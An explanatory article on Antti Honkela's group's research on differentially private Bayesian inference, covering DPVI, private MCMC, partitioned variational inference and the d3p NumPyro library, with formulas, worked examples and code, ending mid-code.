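# Antti Honkela's work on differentially private Bayesian inference

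## Bayesian inference on sensitive data and the problem of privacy

Antti Honkela is a professor of data science at the University of Helsinki, where he leads the Trustworthy Machine Learning group. Bayesian inference is a way of fitting statistical models that also measures the uncertainty of each estimate. Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that the output of a computation reveals only a limited amount about any one person in the data. Honkela has worked on differentially private Bayesian inference since about 2016 with Joonas Jälkö, whom the University of Helsinki's *People* page lists as a postdoctoral researcher in the group, and others. In NVIDIA's *Meet the Researcher* interview, Honkela traced the work to an interest in digital human rights and a belief that privacy would become a bottleneck for machine learning in health. He also called the two fields "a perfect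 combination" because privacy requires extra randomness, and Bayesian methods that model this randomness can quantify its effect on the result.

Much of the early motivation came from genomic data. In the seminar talk *Differentially private Bayesian learning*, Honkela (2017) explained that a genome identifies its owner and cannot be revoked or replaced after a leak, which also affects the owner's relatives and offspring. He also showed that withholding individual records does not solve the problem. Suppose a school releases average weights only for groups of more than 20 people. Anyone who knows the average for Bob's class of 26 and the average for the other 25 students can multiply each average by its group size and subtract to get Bob's exact weight. Honkela therefore wanted a framework that protects against adversaries with arbitrary side information, lets the user set the level of privacy,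 and still holds when an analysis has many steps. Differential privacy meets these requirements.

The argument has since also become a legal one. In FCAI's November 2025 statement *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?*, Honkela noted that Finnish law on the secondary use of health data and the European Health Data Space Act require AI systems developed with such data to be anonymous. He argued that developers need tools such as differential privacy, which lets them prove a limit on what a trained model can reveal about anyone in the training data. But in an interview summarised in *Data Protection Day*, he said that "implementing differential privacy securely is hard".

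### Posteriors, conjugacy and variational inference

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution p(θ) over the model's unknown parameters θ before anyone has seen the data. The likelihood p(x | θ) is the probability that the model assigns to a record x when the parameters are θ. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior, the distribution over the parameters after seeing the data:

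$$p(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_N) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid \theta)$$

For a coin with an unknown probability of heads, the usual prior is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). After h heads and t tails, the posterior is Beta(a + h, b + t). For example, a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), followed by seven heads in ten flips gives Beta(8, 4), with mean 2/3. The beta prior is conjugate to the likelihood, which means the posterior belongs to the same family and has a closed form. The two counts contain all the information in the data about the probability of heads, so statisticians call them sufficient statistics. The exponential family, a class of models that includes the binomial, Poisson and Gaussian distributions, has the same properties. With a conjugate prior, the posterior of any such model depends on the records only through a sum whose size does not grow with the number of records.

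Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes such as the presence of a disease, sets the probability of "yes" for a person with measurements x to 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀβ)), where β is a vector of coefficients. With a Gaussian prior on β, the posterior has no closed form, and no short list of totals can replace the individual records. The model is non-conjugate, like most models that people write for a particular problem.

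Variational inference deals with this by approximation. The analyst picks a simple family of distributions q, often Gaussians, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions. Minimising it directly would require the unknown posterior, but maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) comes to the same thing:

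$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln p(x_i \mid \theta)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right)$$

The sum measures how well q fits the records, and the last term penalizes q for moving away from the prior. In *Differentially Private Variational Inference for Non-conjugate Models*, Jälkö, Dikmen and Honkela (2016) divide the penalty equally among the N records, so the objective has one term per record. The gradient is then also a sum of one contribution per record, and an algorithm can limit each contribution separately.

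### What differential privacy guarantees

A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr(M(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(M(D')\in S) + \delta$$

Smaller values mean stronger privacy. The δ is a small allowance for outputs that break the main bound, and the guarantee is called "pure" DP when δ = 0. Researchers take "differ in one record" to mean either replacing a record or adding or removing one. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so the same algorithm can have twice the ε under the replacement definition.

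With ε = 1 and δ = 0, changing one person's record can make any output at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. Suppose an insurer knows every record but Bob's and thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob has a disease. Seeing the output can raise that probability to at most 73%. At ε = 0.1 the maximum is 52.5%. At ε = 10 it is above 99.99%, so the bound on its own guarantees almost no privacy.

How much noise an algorithm needs depends on its sensitivity, the largest change that one record can cause in the result before noise. If all weights lie between 30 and 60 kg, one student can move the average of N students by at most 30/N kg. The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a double-sided exponential distribution whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. Honkela simulated it on Bob's class, and also ran the subtraction attack on the noisy averages:

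| ε | Students | Mean error of the released average (kg) | Mean error of the attack on Bob's weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 0.12 | 4.49 |
| 1 | 25 | 1.20 | 45.04 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 12.00 | 447.56 |
| 1 | 250 | 0.12 | 45.18 |

At ε = 1, the attacker's typical error exceeds the 30 kg range of possible weights. With ten times as many students, the published average is ten times as accurate, but the attacker's estimate is no better. Privacy therefore reduces accuracy less as the data set grows, which is the reason to hope that private statistics can be useful at all.

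The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise instead. It measures sensitivity, Δ₂, by the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, which suits results with many components, such as gradients. Its noise variance must satisfy

$$\sigma^2 > \frac{2\ln(1.25/\delta)\,\Delta_2^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The formula applies for ε below 1, as Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015) state in *Privacy for Free*. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation of the noise is about 9.7 times the sensitivity.

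Iterative algorithms read the data many times, and each reading adds to the loss. Under basic composition the values of ε and δ simply add up. The advanced composition theorem gives a smaller total for k runs of an (ε, δ)-DP algorithm, in return for an extra allowance δ′:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{tot}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1), \qquad \delta_{\text{tot}} = k\delta + \delta'$$

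A thousand steps at ε = 0.01 cost 10 by simple addition, but about 1.6 by this formula with δ′ = 10⁻⁵.

Subsampling reduces the privacy loss further. If each step uses a random fraction q of the records, most steps do not use Bob's record, and ε shrinks to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) while δ shrinks to qδ. For a step with ε = 1, using a random 1% of the data therefore reduces ε to about 0.017.

Finally, DP is immune to post-processing, meaning no computation on a private output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. This is convenient for Bayesian work because once an analyst has released a private description of a posterior, others can compute as many predictions, intervals or synthetic records from it as they like.

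### Releasing a sample from the posterior

A posterior is a probability distribution, so a random draw from it might hide individuals without added noise. Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues (2013) developed this idea in *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling*. They observed that informative priors give more privacy, because the posterior then depends less on the data, and that every further sample leaks more. Wang and colleagues showed that if the log-likelihood of a single record never exceeds B in absolute value, one posterior sample is 4B-differentially private. This is because swapping a record changes the likelihood and the normalising constant by a factor of at most e^{2B} each. Scaling down the log-likelihood reduces ε and flattens the posterior.

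The boundedness condition fails even for the coin, because the log-likelihood of a head has no lower limit as the probability of heads approaches zero. Foulds, Geumlek and colleagues (2016) show in *On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis* that the method needs an artificial truncation to keep the probability away from 0 and 1. They also point out that, for a fixed ε, the flattening makes the private posterior wider than the true one by the same factor however many flips there are, as if part of the data were missing.

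A further difficulty with complicated models, which Honkela's group stressed, is that the guarantee concerns draws from the exact posterior, while practical samplers are nearly always approximate. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that if the sampler's distribution is within a distance δ of the true posterior for every possible data set, the guarantee still holds with an additional term (1 + e^ε)δ. But an analyst seldom has proof that a sampler is that close, and a plot that looks converged does not prove it. Jälkö and colleagues called the original result mathematically elegant but not practically useful.

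*On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) makes it much clearer when a posterior draw is private. It gives an exact expression for the Rényi divergence, a measure of distance that converts into ε and δ, between the posteriors of two neighbouring data sets. This divergence depends only on how the log-likelihood ratio of the changed record varies over the posterior, so a uniform bound on the likelihood is no longer necessary. For a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.1 and 0.9, one draw has ε = 4.4. Narrowing the range to between 0.3 and 0.7 lowers ε to 1.7.

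Their result for logistic regression is less encouraging. With measurement vectors of length at most 1 and a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1 on each coefficient, the bound is ε ≈ 11.6 for δ = 10⁻⁵, and it does not improve with more data. Reaching ε = 1 with this bound would require a prior standard deviation of about 0.1, a very strong assumption for most purposes. The mean of Gaussian data is an easier case, because if all records lie in a fixed interval, the privacy loss from replacing one of them goes to zero as the data set grows.

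Maciazek (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gaussian Process Posterior Sampling*, reaches a similar conclusion for Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions. Making the draws more random is not enough, because the posterior covariance itself depends on where the data points lie. In his experiments, an attack that guesses whether a given point was in the training set still worked to some extent when only the scale of the randomness increased, but its success rate fell towards chance under stronger regularisation.

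Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, are more sceptical of posterior sampling. They write that the true posterior is not private in many natural settings, including mean estimation and linear regression. This is compatible with Zhou and Liu's positive results, which assume limits on the records; without limits, one extreme value can move the posterior mean arbitrarily far. Chen and colleagues add that a single sample is of little use for summarising posterior uncertainty. Their algorithms privately estimate the posterior mean for Gaussian models, with error close to the best possible. They also criticise the alternatives to posterior sampling, including work by Honkela's group, for having accuracy guarantees that are either unknown or meaningful only in low dimensions.

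### Adding noise to sufficient statistics

For conjugate models, a better option is to add noise to the data summaries that determine the posterior. For the coin, these are the counts of heads and tails, and the posterior is then computed from the noisy counts as usual. Foulds and colleagues analysed this method for exponential families in general. Changing one flip alters the two counts by 2 in total, whatever the number of flips, so the noise matters less as data accumulate. In the limit, the method is as efficient as inference without privacy. In a simulation by Foulds and colleagues with ε = 0.1, posterior sampling was more accurate only at around ten observations. Zhang, Rubinstein and Dimitrakakis (2016), in *On the Differential Privacy of Bayesian Inference*, likewise added noise to the Bayesian updates in networks of discrete variables.

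A guarantee of efficiency in the limit of large data is of little use with a few hundred patients. *Efficient differentially private learning improves drug sensitivity prediction* (Honkela, Das and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem for Bayesian linear regression. The task was to predict how strongly cancer cell lines respond to a drug from the activity of their genes, using measurements of 265 drugs on 985 cell lines. The model needs only three sums over the data: the products of the inputs with each other, the products of inputs and response, and the squared responses. The method adds Laplace noise to each sum. After tests on synthetic data, the authors gave 35% of the privacy budget to the first sum, 60% to the second and 5% to the third.

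Two further measures reduced the noise. Honkela and his colleagues cut 17,490 genes to 64 using prior knowledge about cancer mutations, and used only ten genes in the main comparison. They also clipped outlying values to a fixed interval, so that a few extreme records would not determine how much noise was needed. In simulations, the best interval could extend less than half a standard deviation from the mean, which distorts most of the data points. Clipping this tightly slightly hurts ordinary regression but greatly helps the private version. Without clipping, the private method could not improve on a model trained on ten unprotected cell lines.

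At ε = 2, the private method with 800 samples performed about as well as non-private lasso regression with 200; lasso had been the best method using only gene-expression data in an earlier prediction challenge. Needing four times as much data is acceptable where privacy rules would otherwise make the data unavailable. With equal amounts of data, however, lasso was clearly better on rank correlation, one of the two accuracy measures. The intervals also depended on standard deviations computed from the private data. Because the three noisy sums already used the entire stated privacy budget, a real deployment would have to account for this additional leak. Zoltan Gaspari, a reviewer for the journal, thought the correlations were too low to matter biologically even in the best cases. The authors replied that the study was a proof of principle.

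The model also treated the noisy sums as if they were noise-free. Honkela and colleagues wrote that this could be improved, and *Differentially Private Bayesian Inference for Exponential Families* (2018) presented a method that accounts for the noise. The restriction to exponential families is harder to remove, because logistic regression has no fixed-size sums to perturb.

### Adding noise to gradients

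Wang and colleagues used gradients, which exist for almost any model, in a private form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC algorithms move through the space of parameters so that the points they visit come to resemble draws from the posterior. Each step of the private version computes a gradient on a random batch of records, uses it to update the parameters and adds Gaussian noise. The sampler needs some noise anyway, and when the steps are small enough, that noise is also enough for privacy. The privacy guarantee holds for the entire sequence of parameters and does not depend on convergence, which avoids the main weakness of exact posterior sampling.

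However, every step uses some of the privacy budget. For a fixed total ε, more steps require more noise at each step, but a sampler needs many steps to reach the region where the posterior is high and then explore it. Wang and colleagues suggested making about 2N passes over a dataset of N records, and acknowledged that the samples are usually worse than exact posterior draws. An analyst who stops early to save budget may get a poor approximation of the posterior, even though the privacy guarantee is valid.

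Jälkö and colleagues kept the noisy gradients and replaced the sampler with variational inference. They expected a good optimiser to make better use of a limited number of gradient evaluations. The fitted distribution is also a compact summary of the posterior, and because post-processing preserves differential privacy, anyone can draw unlimited samples from it without further privacy loss.

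## Private variational inference for non-conjugate models

Jälkö, Dikmen and Honkela described a first version of differentially private variational inference (DPVI) at a 2016 workshop and presented the full algorithm at the UAI conference in 2017. DPVI adds clipping and noise to doubly stochastic variational inference, which Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla published in 2014. That method needs only the gradient of the log-likelihood, which software can compute automatically. DPVI therefore works for a wide range of models, if their parameters are continuous and their likelihood is a product over records.

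### One step of the algorithm

In its usual form, DPVI approximates the posterior by a Gaussian with a mean m and a standard deviation s for each model parameter, and no correlations between parameters. The algorithm adjusts all these means and standard deviations, which together form the vector ξ. The analyst first chooses a sampling fraction q, a number of steps T, a clipping threshold c, a noise level σ and a learning rate η. Each step then works as follows:

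1. Pick each record with probability q. The chosen records form the batch U.
2. Draw a vector z of standard normal numbers and set θ = m + s ⊙ z, where ⊙ means multiplication component by component.
3. For each record i in the batch, compute the gradient gᵢ of that record's term in the ELBO with respect to ξ.
4. Clip each gradient to length c or less: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/c).
5. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise to every component:

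$$\tilde g = \sum_{i\in U}\bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\,4c^2\sigma^2 I)$$

6. Add the square of g̃ to a running total G, component by component, and update ξ ← ξ + η g̃/√G.

The second step is called the reparametrisation trick. The ELBO contains an average over θ, and the distribution of θ changes with m and s, so the average is awkward to differentiate. Writing θ as m + s ⊙ z leaves all the randomness in z, whose distribution is fixed, so the derivatives with respect to m and s can be taken inside the average. A single draw of z then gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient. Drawing z causes no privacy loss, because z does not depend on the data.

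Jälkö (2017), in *Privacy-aware variational inference*, his master's thesis, writes out the gradients for logistic regression. Let the label yᵢ be +1 or −1, let the prior be standard normal, and let pᵢ be the probability that the model with parameters θ assigns to the label that record i actually has. With the KL penalty divided among N records, the contributions to the mean and standard deviation of coefficient k are

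$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial m_k} = y_i x_{ik}(1-p_i) - \frac{m_k}{N}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial s_k} = y_i x_{ik} z_k (1-p_i) + \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{s_k}-s_k\right)$$

The factor 1 − pᵢ is close to zero for a person whose outcome the model predicts well. People with unusual outcomes or extreme measurements have the longest gradients, so clipping affects them most.

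Suppose that ξ has only two components and Bob's gradient is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so clipping at c = 1 divides it by 5 and gives (0.6, 0.8). If the clipped gradients of the other 199 people in the batch add up to (39.4, −20.8), the total is (40, −20). With σ = 4, the noise in each component has standard deviation 2 × 1 × 4 = 8. Adding a noise draw of (5.2, −9.6) gives (45.2, −29.6). The noise is about ten times as large as Bob's contribution, but it changes the direction of the total only slightly.

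If G starts at zero, the first update moves each component by exactly η, in this example up for the first and down for the second. Later steps shrink as G grows. This step-size rule, called AdaGrad, also limits the effect of an unusually large noise draw, which is why Jälkö chose it.

### Doubled noise and the link to DP-SGD

The noise has standard deviation 2cσ because DPVI treats two data sets as neighbours when one record replaces another. If someone with the clipped gradient (−0.6, −0.8) takes Bob's place, the total changes from (40, −20) to (38.8, −21.6), a change of length 2, which is twice the clipping threshold. If Bob left the data set and nobody replaced him, the total would change by at most 1, and noise with standard deviation cσ would be enough.

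Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use this second definition for DP-SGD, their algorithm for training neural networks. DP-SGD also uses random batches, clipped per-example gradients and Gaussian noise, and Jälkö and colleagues acknowledge that DPVI is very similar to it. The main difference is that DP-SGD finds one value for each weight of a network, while DPVI finds a mean and a standard deviation for each parameter of a statistical model, and so needs the random draw of θ.

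Both algorithms add noise at every step rather than once to the final result. Abadi and colleagues explain that there is generally no useful bound on how far one record can move the end point of a long optimisation, so noise scaled to the worst case would destroy the result. A single clipped gradient has a known maximum length, whatever the model, so the noise at each step can be scaled to that length.

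The similarity also lets DPVI use the moments accountant, the method that Abadi and colleagues invented to compute the total privacy loss. For an output o, the privacy loss is the logarithm of Pr(M(D) = o)/Pr(M(D′) = o), a random quantity because the output is random. The advanced composition theorem describes each step by a single pair (ε, δ) and so ignores that most outputs lose much less than ε. The moments accountant keeps more of the distribution. For a range of values λ it bounds α(λ), the logarithm of the expected value of exp(λ × loss), adds these bounds over all steps, and converts the sum at the end:

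$$\delta = \min_{\lambda}\, \exp\left(\alpha_{\text{total}}(\lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon\right)$$

For 10,000 steps on random 1% batches with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the strong composition theorem gives 9.34 for the same algorithm and noise. One person's data can make an output about 3.5 times as likely under the first bound and more than 11,000 times as likely under the second. The moments accountant also makes long runs practical, since the required noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

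When the conference paper converts from one definition of neighbours to the other, it assumes that both ε and δ double. Jälkö's thesis proves that δ instead grows by a factor of 1 + e^ε, which is slightly more than two. For a total ε of 0.5, this makes δ about 14% larger than stated, which hardly matters in practice.

### Variables that belong to one record

Many models contain latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that describe individual records. In a mixture model, for example, each person belongs to one of several groups, but the analyst does not know which. The gradient for Bob's group membership comes mainly from Bob's own record. In the example above, its length would be at most 1, while the noise would have a standard deviation of 8. A larger data set would not help, because nobody else's record adds to the signal. This is expected, because differential privacy is designed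 to hide this kind of information about one person.

Jälkö and colleagues recommend removing such variables by integrating them out. For a mixture of K Gaussians, the likelihood of a record becomes a sum over the groups to which it could belong:

$$p(x_i \mid \pi, \mu, \tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x_i;\, \mu_k, \tau_k I)$$

Only the group proportions π, centres μ and variances τ remain, and every record carries information about them. The sum makes the model non-conjugate, but DPVI can still fit it.

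When the integral is too hard, a trusted data holder can update the latent variables without noise and never release them, adding noise only to the summaries that determine the shared parameters. *Variational Bayes In Private Settings (VIPS)* (Park, 2016) takes a related approach by adding noise to expected sufficient statistics. VIPS requires a conjugate exponential family model. Logistic regression can be put in that form with auxiliary variables, but DPVI does not require such a reformulation for each new likelihood.

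### Experiments on prediction

Jälkö and colleagues tested DPVI on two logistic regressions and a mixture model. One regression predicted whether a sea snail has more or fewer than ten rings, using the Abalone data (4,177 snails, eight attributes). The other predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult data (48,842 people, 14 attributes). They fitted the mixture model to synthetic points from five Gaussians in the plane, centred at (0, 0) and (±2, ±2). They compared DPVI with DP-SGLD, the private Langevin sampler of Wang and colleagues.

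| Data | Training records | Records per batch | Steps | Clipping threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | about 3,340 | 167 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Adult | about 39,070 | 195 | 2,000 | 75 |
| Gaussian mixture | 1,000 | about 3 | 3,000 | 5 |

On both real data sets, DPVI with the moments accountant came very close to the accuracy of non-private logistic regression at ε below 0.5, averaged over ten runs. It was also clearly more accurate than DP-SGLD. Part of this advantage came from better accounting, but DPVI was still more accurate when both methods used advanced composition. The comparison in which only DPVI used the moments accountant is less fair, since other researchers later adapted the accountant to private Langevin sampling.

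The privacy guarantee in these tests is weaker than ε alone suggests. Jälkö's thesis reports δ = 0.001 for the logistic regressions, whereas Abadi and colleagues recommend a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records. A δ of 0.001 would in principle allow an algorithm to publish each record outright with a probability of one in a thousand, which would expose an average of about 39 people in the Adult training set. DPVI does not publish records, but the same runs would have a higher ε at a δ suited to the Adult data.

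For the mixture model, Jälkö and colleagues measured how much probability the fitted model gave to 100 new points. DPVI did well at small ε, but DP-SGLD did better at looser privacy, even though DPVI's fitted components looked much closer to the truth when plotted. The batch size may be part of the explanation. A sampling fraction of 0.003 gives about three records per batch, and Jälkö and colleagues warn that noise dominates the gradient in batches of only a few records.

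In the thesis, Jälkö repeated the test with ten times the sampling fraction, tighter clusters and a clipping threshold of 1, and DPVI outperformed DP-SGLD. In the run that Jälkö plotted, DPVI found one of the five centres almost exactly and three fairly well, while DP-SGLD found two very accurately and missed two almost completely. Jälkö and colleagues ran both methods with particular settings, so it seems safest to conclude that neither is better for mixtures in general.

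All of these tests measure prediction, and the classification tests are nearly blind to the quality of the uncertainty. To classify a person, Jälkö computed the probability of "yes" from the fitted Gaussian with the approximation

$$\Pr(y=1 \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\kappa a)}, \qquad a = m^{\top}x, \quad \kappa = \left(1+\frac{\pi v}{8}\right)^{-1/2}$$

where v is the variance of the score θᵀx under the approximate posterior. The prediction is "yes" when the probability exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when a is positive. The variance moves the probability towards or away from 0.5 but never across it. DPVI could therefore have reached the same accuracy with standard deviations that were wrong by a factor of ten, as long as the means were right. Later work gives reason for concern: Jälkö, Prediger and colleagues (2022), in *DPVIm*, found that the noise in DPVI affects the standard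 deviations more than the means, and Alrawajfeh, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Noise-Aware Differentially Private Variational Inference*, developed a method that includes the privacy noise in the posterior.

### Clipping, tuning and simpler approximations

Clipping can change the solution as well as slow convergence. At the optimum the gradients of all records sum to zero, but the individual gradients do not, so clipping still shortens some of them. Suppose three records have the values 0, 0 and 9, and we estimate their mean m using the gradients 0 − m, 0 − m and 9 − m. Without clipping, the optimiser stops at m = 3, where the gradients are −3, −3 and 6. Clipping at c = 1 changes these to −1, −1 and 1, which do not sum to zero, so the optimiser continues to m = 0.5.

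Taking more steps or adding more data of the same kind does not remove this error. The distortion is sometimes useful because it limits the influence of outliers, but in a medical study the patients with extreme values may be the ones who matter.

A higher clipping threshold reduces the distortion but increases the noise in proportion. In the workshop paper *Differentially Private Automatic Differentiation Variational Inference (DP-ADVI)*, Jälkö, Dikmen and Honkela compared thresholds from 0.5 to 2.5 on Abalone. Tight clipping helped when ε was small but hurt when it was large, so the best threshold depends on the privacy level as well as on the model and data. On Adult, by contrast, Jälkö found almost the same accuracy at every threshold tested above 10, up to 100.

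Analysts normally choose such settings by trying several and keeping the one that performs best on held-out data. Under differential privacy, every trial uses some of the privacy budget. Ten trials at ε = 0.5 use a total of ε = 5 by simple addition, before the analyst has released anything useful. The number of steps is also hard to choose, because the exact gradients must stay secret and the analyst cannot use them to check whether the optimiser has converged. Jälkö and colleagues say that one may have to pick a number that seems large enough.

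The thesis suggests finding a small threshold that works without privacy and then using it in the private run. Doing this search on the sensitive data would leak information that the stated ε does not cover. Similarly, the published accuracies show what DPVI can achieve with suitable settings, but do not account for the privacy loss from finding them. The best argument for DPVI is that a fairly wide range of settings worked in these experiments, but the experiments covered only two small regressions and one mixture, which is not much evidence for an analyst with a new model.

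Jälkö and colleagues expect that a Gaussian without correlations may be a better approximation under privacy than one with a full covariance matrix, although the full one is usually better without privacy. For a model with d parameters, the simpler Gaussian has 2d numbers to fit, while the full one has d + d(d + 1)/2. For d = 100, that is 200 against 5,150. Every number receives its own noise, and the longer gradient vector usually needs a higher clipping threshold, which increases the noise further.

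This advice is sensible for prediction but less so for estimating uncertainty, because the simpler Gaussian understates each parameter's uncertainty when the parameters are correlated, even without added noise.

### Private MCMC

*Differentially Private Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Heikkilä, Jälkö and colleagues, 2019) returned to sampling but avoided gradients, so its method also works for discrete variables. At each step, the sampler proposes new parameters θ′ and computes Δ, which measures on a log scale how much better θ′ fits the data and prior than the current θ, with a correction for the proposal distribution. It moves to θ′ if Δ + V > 0, where V is a random number from the logistic distribution. This rule, the Barker test, produces correct posterior samples in the long run.

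V has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.3, so the test already contains noise. Heikkilä and colleagues split V into a remainder and a Gaussian part, which has variance 2 in their main analysis and hides each person's contribution to Δ. The privacy guarantee covers every accept-or-reject decision and holds even if the sampler has not converged.

The test limits how much noise can be added, so each record's influence has to be small. With batches of b records out of N, the log-likelihood of one record may change by at most √b/N between θ and θ′. For a million records and batches of 1,000, the limit is about 0.00003, which requires either tiny moves or heavy clipping.

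The experiment on a two-parameter mixture therefore used a log-likelihood multiplied by about 0.0001, which flattened the posterior. The private samples were nearly indistinguishable from non-private samples of the same flattened posterior, which confirms that the privacy mechanism does little harm to the sampler. But that posterior is about as wide as one from 100 records, so an analyst doesn't get the precision that the data set's million records would normally provide.

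The authors also used DPVI with ε = 0.21 to find a starting point, so the sampler would not use up privacy budget reaching plausible parameters. They suggest combining the two methods more generally, using DPVI for fast initial progress and MCMC for accurate posterior variances.

### Data held by several organisations

Hospitals that want to fit a joint model may be unable to pool their records. They could run DPVI by sending gradients to a server at every step, but this requires a lot of communication and a trusted way to add up the gradients. In *Differentially private partitioned variational inference*, Heikkilä, Ashman and colleagues (2022) let each hospital do more of the computation locally. The approximate posterior is a product of the prior and one factor per hospital. Each hospital updates its factor using its own data, with the product of the prior and the other factors serving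 as its prior, and sends back only the change.

"Differentially Private Partitioned Variational Inference" compares three ways to make partitioned variational inference private. In the first, a client such as a hospital runs DP-SGD locally, and every local step uses some of its privacy budget. In the other two, the hospital splits its data into parts, fits each part separately, and adds noise to the combined change in parameters, so it uses privacy budget only once per message to the server. The parts either contribute through an average ("local averaging") or act as separate small hospitals ("virtual clients").

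The experiments used logistic regression on Adult and on MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records used to predict deaths in hospital, with ten data holders, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Centralised DPVI was the strong baseline. Local DP-SGD always performed slightly worse than this baseline but needed about a hundredth of the communication. Virtual clients matched the baseline in several settings when a trusted aggregator added up the changes, because each data holder could then add less noise.

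With 200 data holders and few records each, local DP-SGD performed clearly worse than the methods that used the aggregator. But for a small Bayesian neural network, local DP-SGD came close to the baseline, while the other two methods did worse and were more likely to diverge. The right choice of method therefore depends on the model and on how many records each data holder has. The stated privacy budgets again exclude the privacy loss from tuning.

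### Neural networks

Jamoussi, Dridi and colleagues (2026), who work outside Honkela's group, applied private variational inference to a larger network in *DP-IVON-GRADSQ*. They cite earlier work finding that private variational methods for neural networks are slow and can give less reliable probabilities than private Langevin sampling, so DPVI's advantage on small regressions may not carry over. Their method builds on IVON, an optimiser that fits a Gaussian over the network's weights with roughly as much computation as ordinary training. IVON estimates curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as a weight changes, and gives weights with higher curvature a smaller variance.

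The usual curvature estimate multiplies the gradient by the random deviation of the sampled weights from their mean, which would mix sampling noise with privacy noise. Jamoussi and colleagues instead square the noisy gradient, subtract the known variance of the privacy noise, and replace negative results with zero. This needs no further access to the data, so it adds no privacy loss.

They compared the method with DP-SGD and DP-Adam on the CIFAR-10 image classification task, using three random seeds. Its accuracy was competitive at large ε, and its predicted confidence matched its accuracy best at large and moderate ε. Under strong privacy, both accuracy and this match worsened faster than they did for the strongest baseline, especially with small batches.

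The authors suspect that the subtraction step is the cause. Late in training the true gradients are small, so subtracting the noise variance often leaves zero, which gives the optimiser no information about curvature. The variances of the weights, which are the reason to use a Bayesian method, become unreliable.

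## Private probabilistic programming and the d3p library

The original DPVI code had a separate implementation for each model, so analysts had to rewrite the algorithm for each new model. *d3p* (Prediger, Loppi and colleagues, 2022, with Honkela as last author) introduced a Python package that removes this step. The package uses probabilistic programming, in which the user writes a statistical model as code and the system performs the inference. At the time, the major frameworks, such as Stan, Pyro and PyMC, had no private inference. Libraries such as TensorFlow Privacy offered private optimisers, but users had to connect these to a statistical model themselves.

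d3p extends the framework NumPyro. Phan, Pradhan and Jankowiak (2019), in *Composable Effects for Flexible and Accelerated Probabilistic Programming in NumPyro*, describe how NumPyro builds on JAX, a library that differentiates Python functions automatically, compiles them for graphics processors (GPUs) and applies them to many inputs in parallel.

### From a model to a private posterior

In NumPyro, a logistic regression with d measurements per person takes a few lines:

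```python
def model(x, y, N):
    beta = sample("beta", Normal(0, 4).expand([d]).to_event(1))
    with plate("people", N, x.shape[0]):
        sample("y", Bernoulli(logits=x @ beta), obs=y)
```

The function describes how the data could have arisen. It draws the coefficients from a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 4, then draws each person's outcome with the probability the coefficients imply. The argument `obs=y` marks the outcomes as known, so the last line supplies the likelihood.

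A second function, the guide, defines the approximating family:

```python
def guide(x, y, N):
    m = param("m", jnp.zeros(d))
    s = jnp.exp(param("log_s", jnp.zeros(d)))
    sample("beta", Normal(m, s).to_event(1))
```

This is the uncorrelated Gaussian that DPVI normally uses. The exponential keeps the standard deviations positive while the optimiser adjusts their logarithms freely. NumPyro can also generate this kind of guide automatically.

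The user passes both functions to NumPyro's `SVI` class for ordinary variational inference, or to d3p's `DPSVI` class for private inference. `DPSVI` has the same interface but clips and perturbs the gradients at each step. The user still has to choose ε, δ, the batch size, the number of steps, the clipping threshold and an optimiser. The function `approximate_sigma` then finds the noise level.

Choosing the clipping threshold remains difficult. Prediger and colleagues use 1 in their logistic regression example, while the *d3p* package page uses 10 for the same model, and neither source includes a rule for choosing. Users also get little help choosing ε, because how it relates to concrete risks is still an open research question. The developers mention the common practice of keeping ε at or below 1 and δ below 1/N, but the software does not enforce it.

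The `plate` line declares that the records are independent given the parameters. It also sets how much each record counts relative to the prior, which d3p needs because it computes each person's gradient as if the batch contained only that person. With 500 records, `plate` multiplies each person's log-likelihood by 500 before d3p averages over the batch. Without this scaling, the prior would have 500 times too much weight, and the fitted posterior would be about as wide as one from a single record.

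Changing the model is easy. Suppose the records come from several countries, and public statistics g describe each country. A hierarchical model gives every country its own coefficients, centred on values that depend on these statistics through an unknown matrix M. For five measurements, three countries and three statistics per country, the changes to the model are:

```python
M = sample("M", Normal(0, 4).expand([5, 3]).to_event(2))
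with plate("countries", 3):
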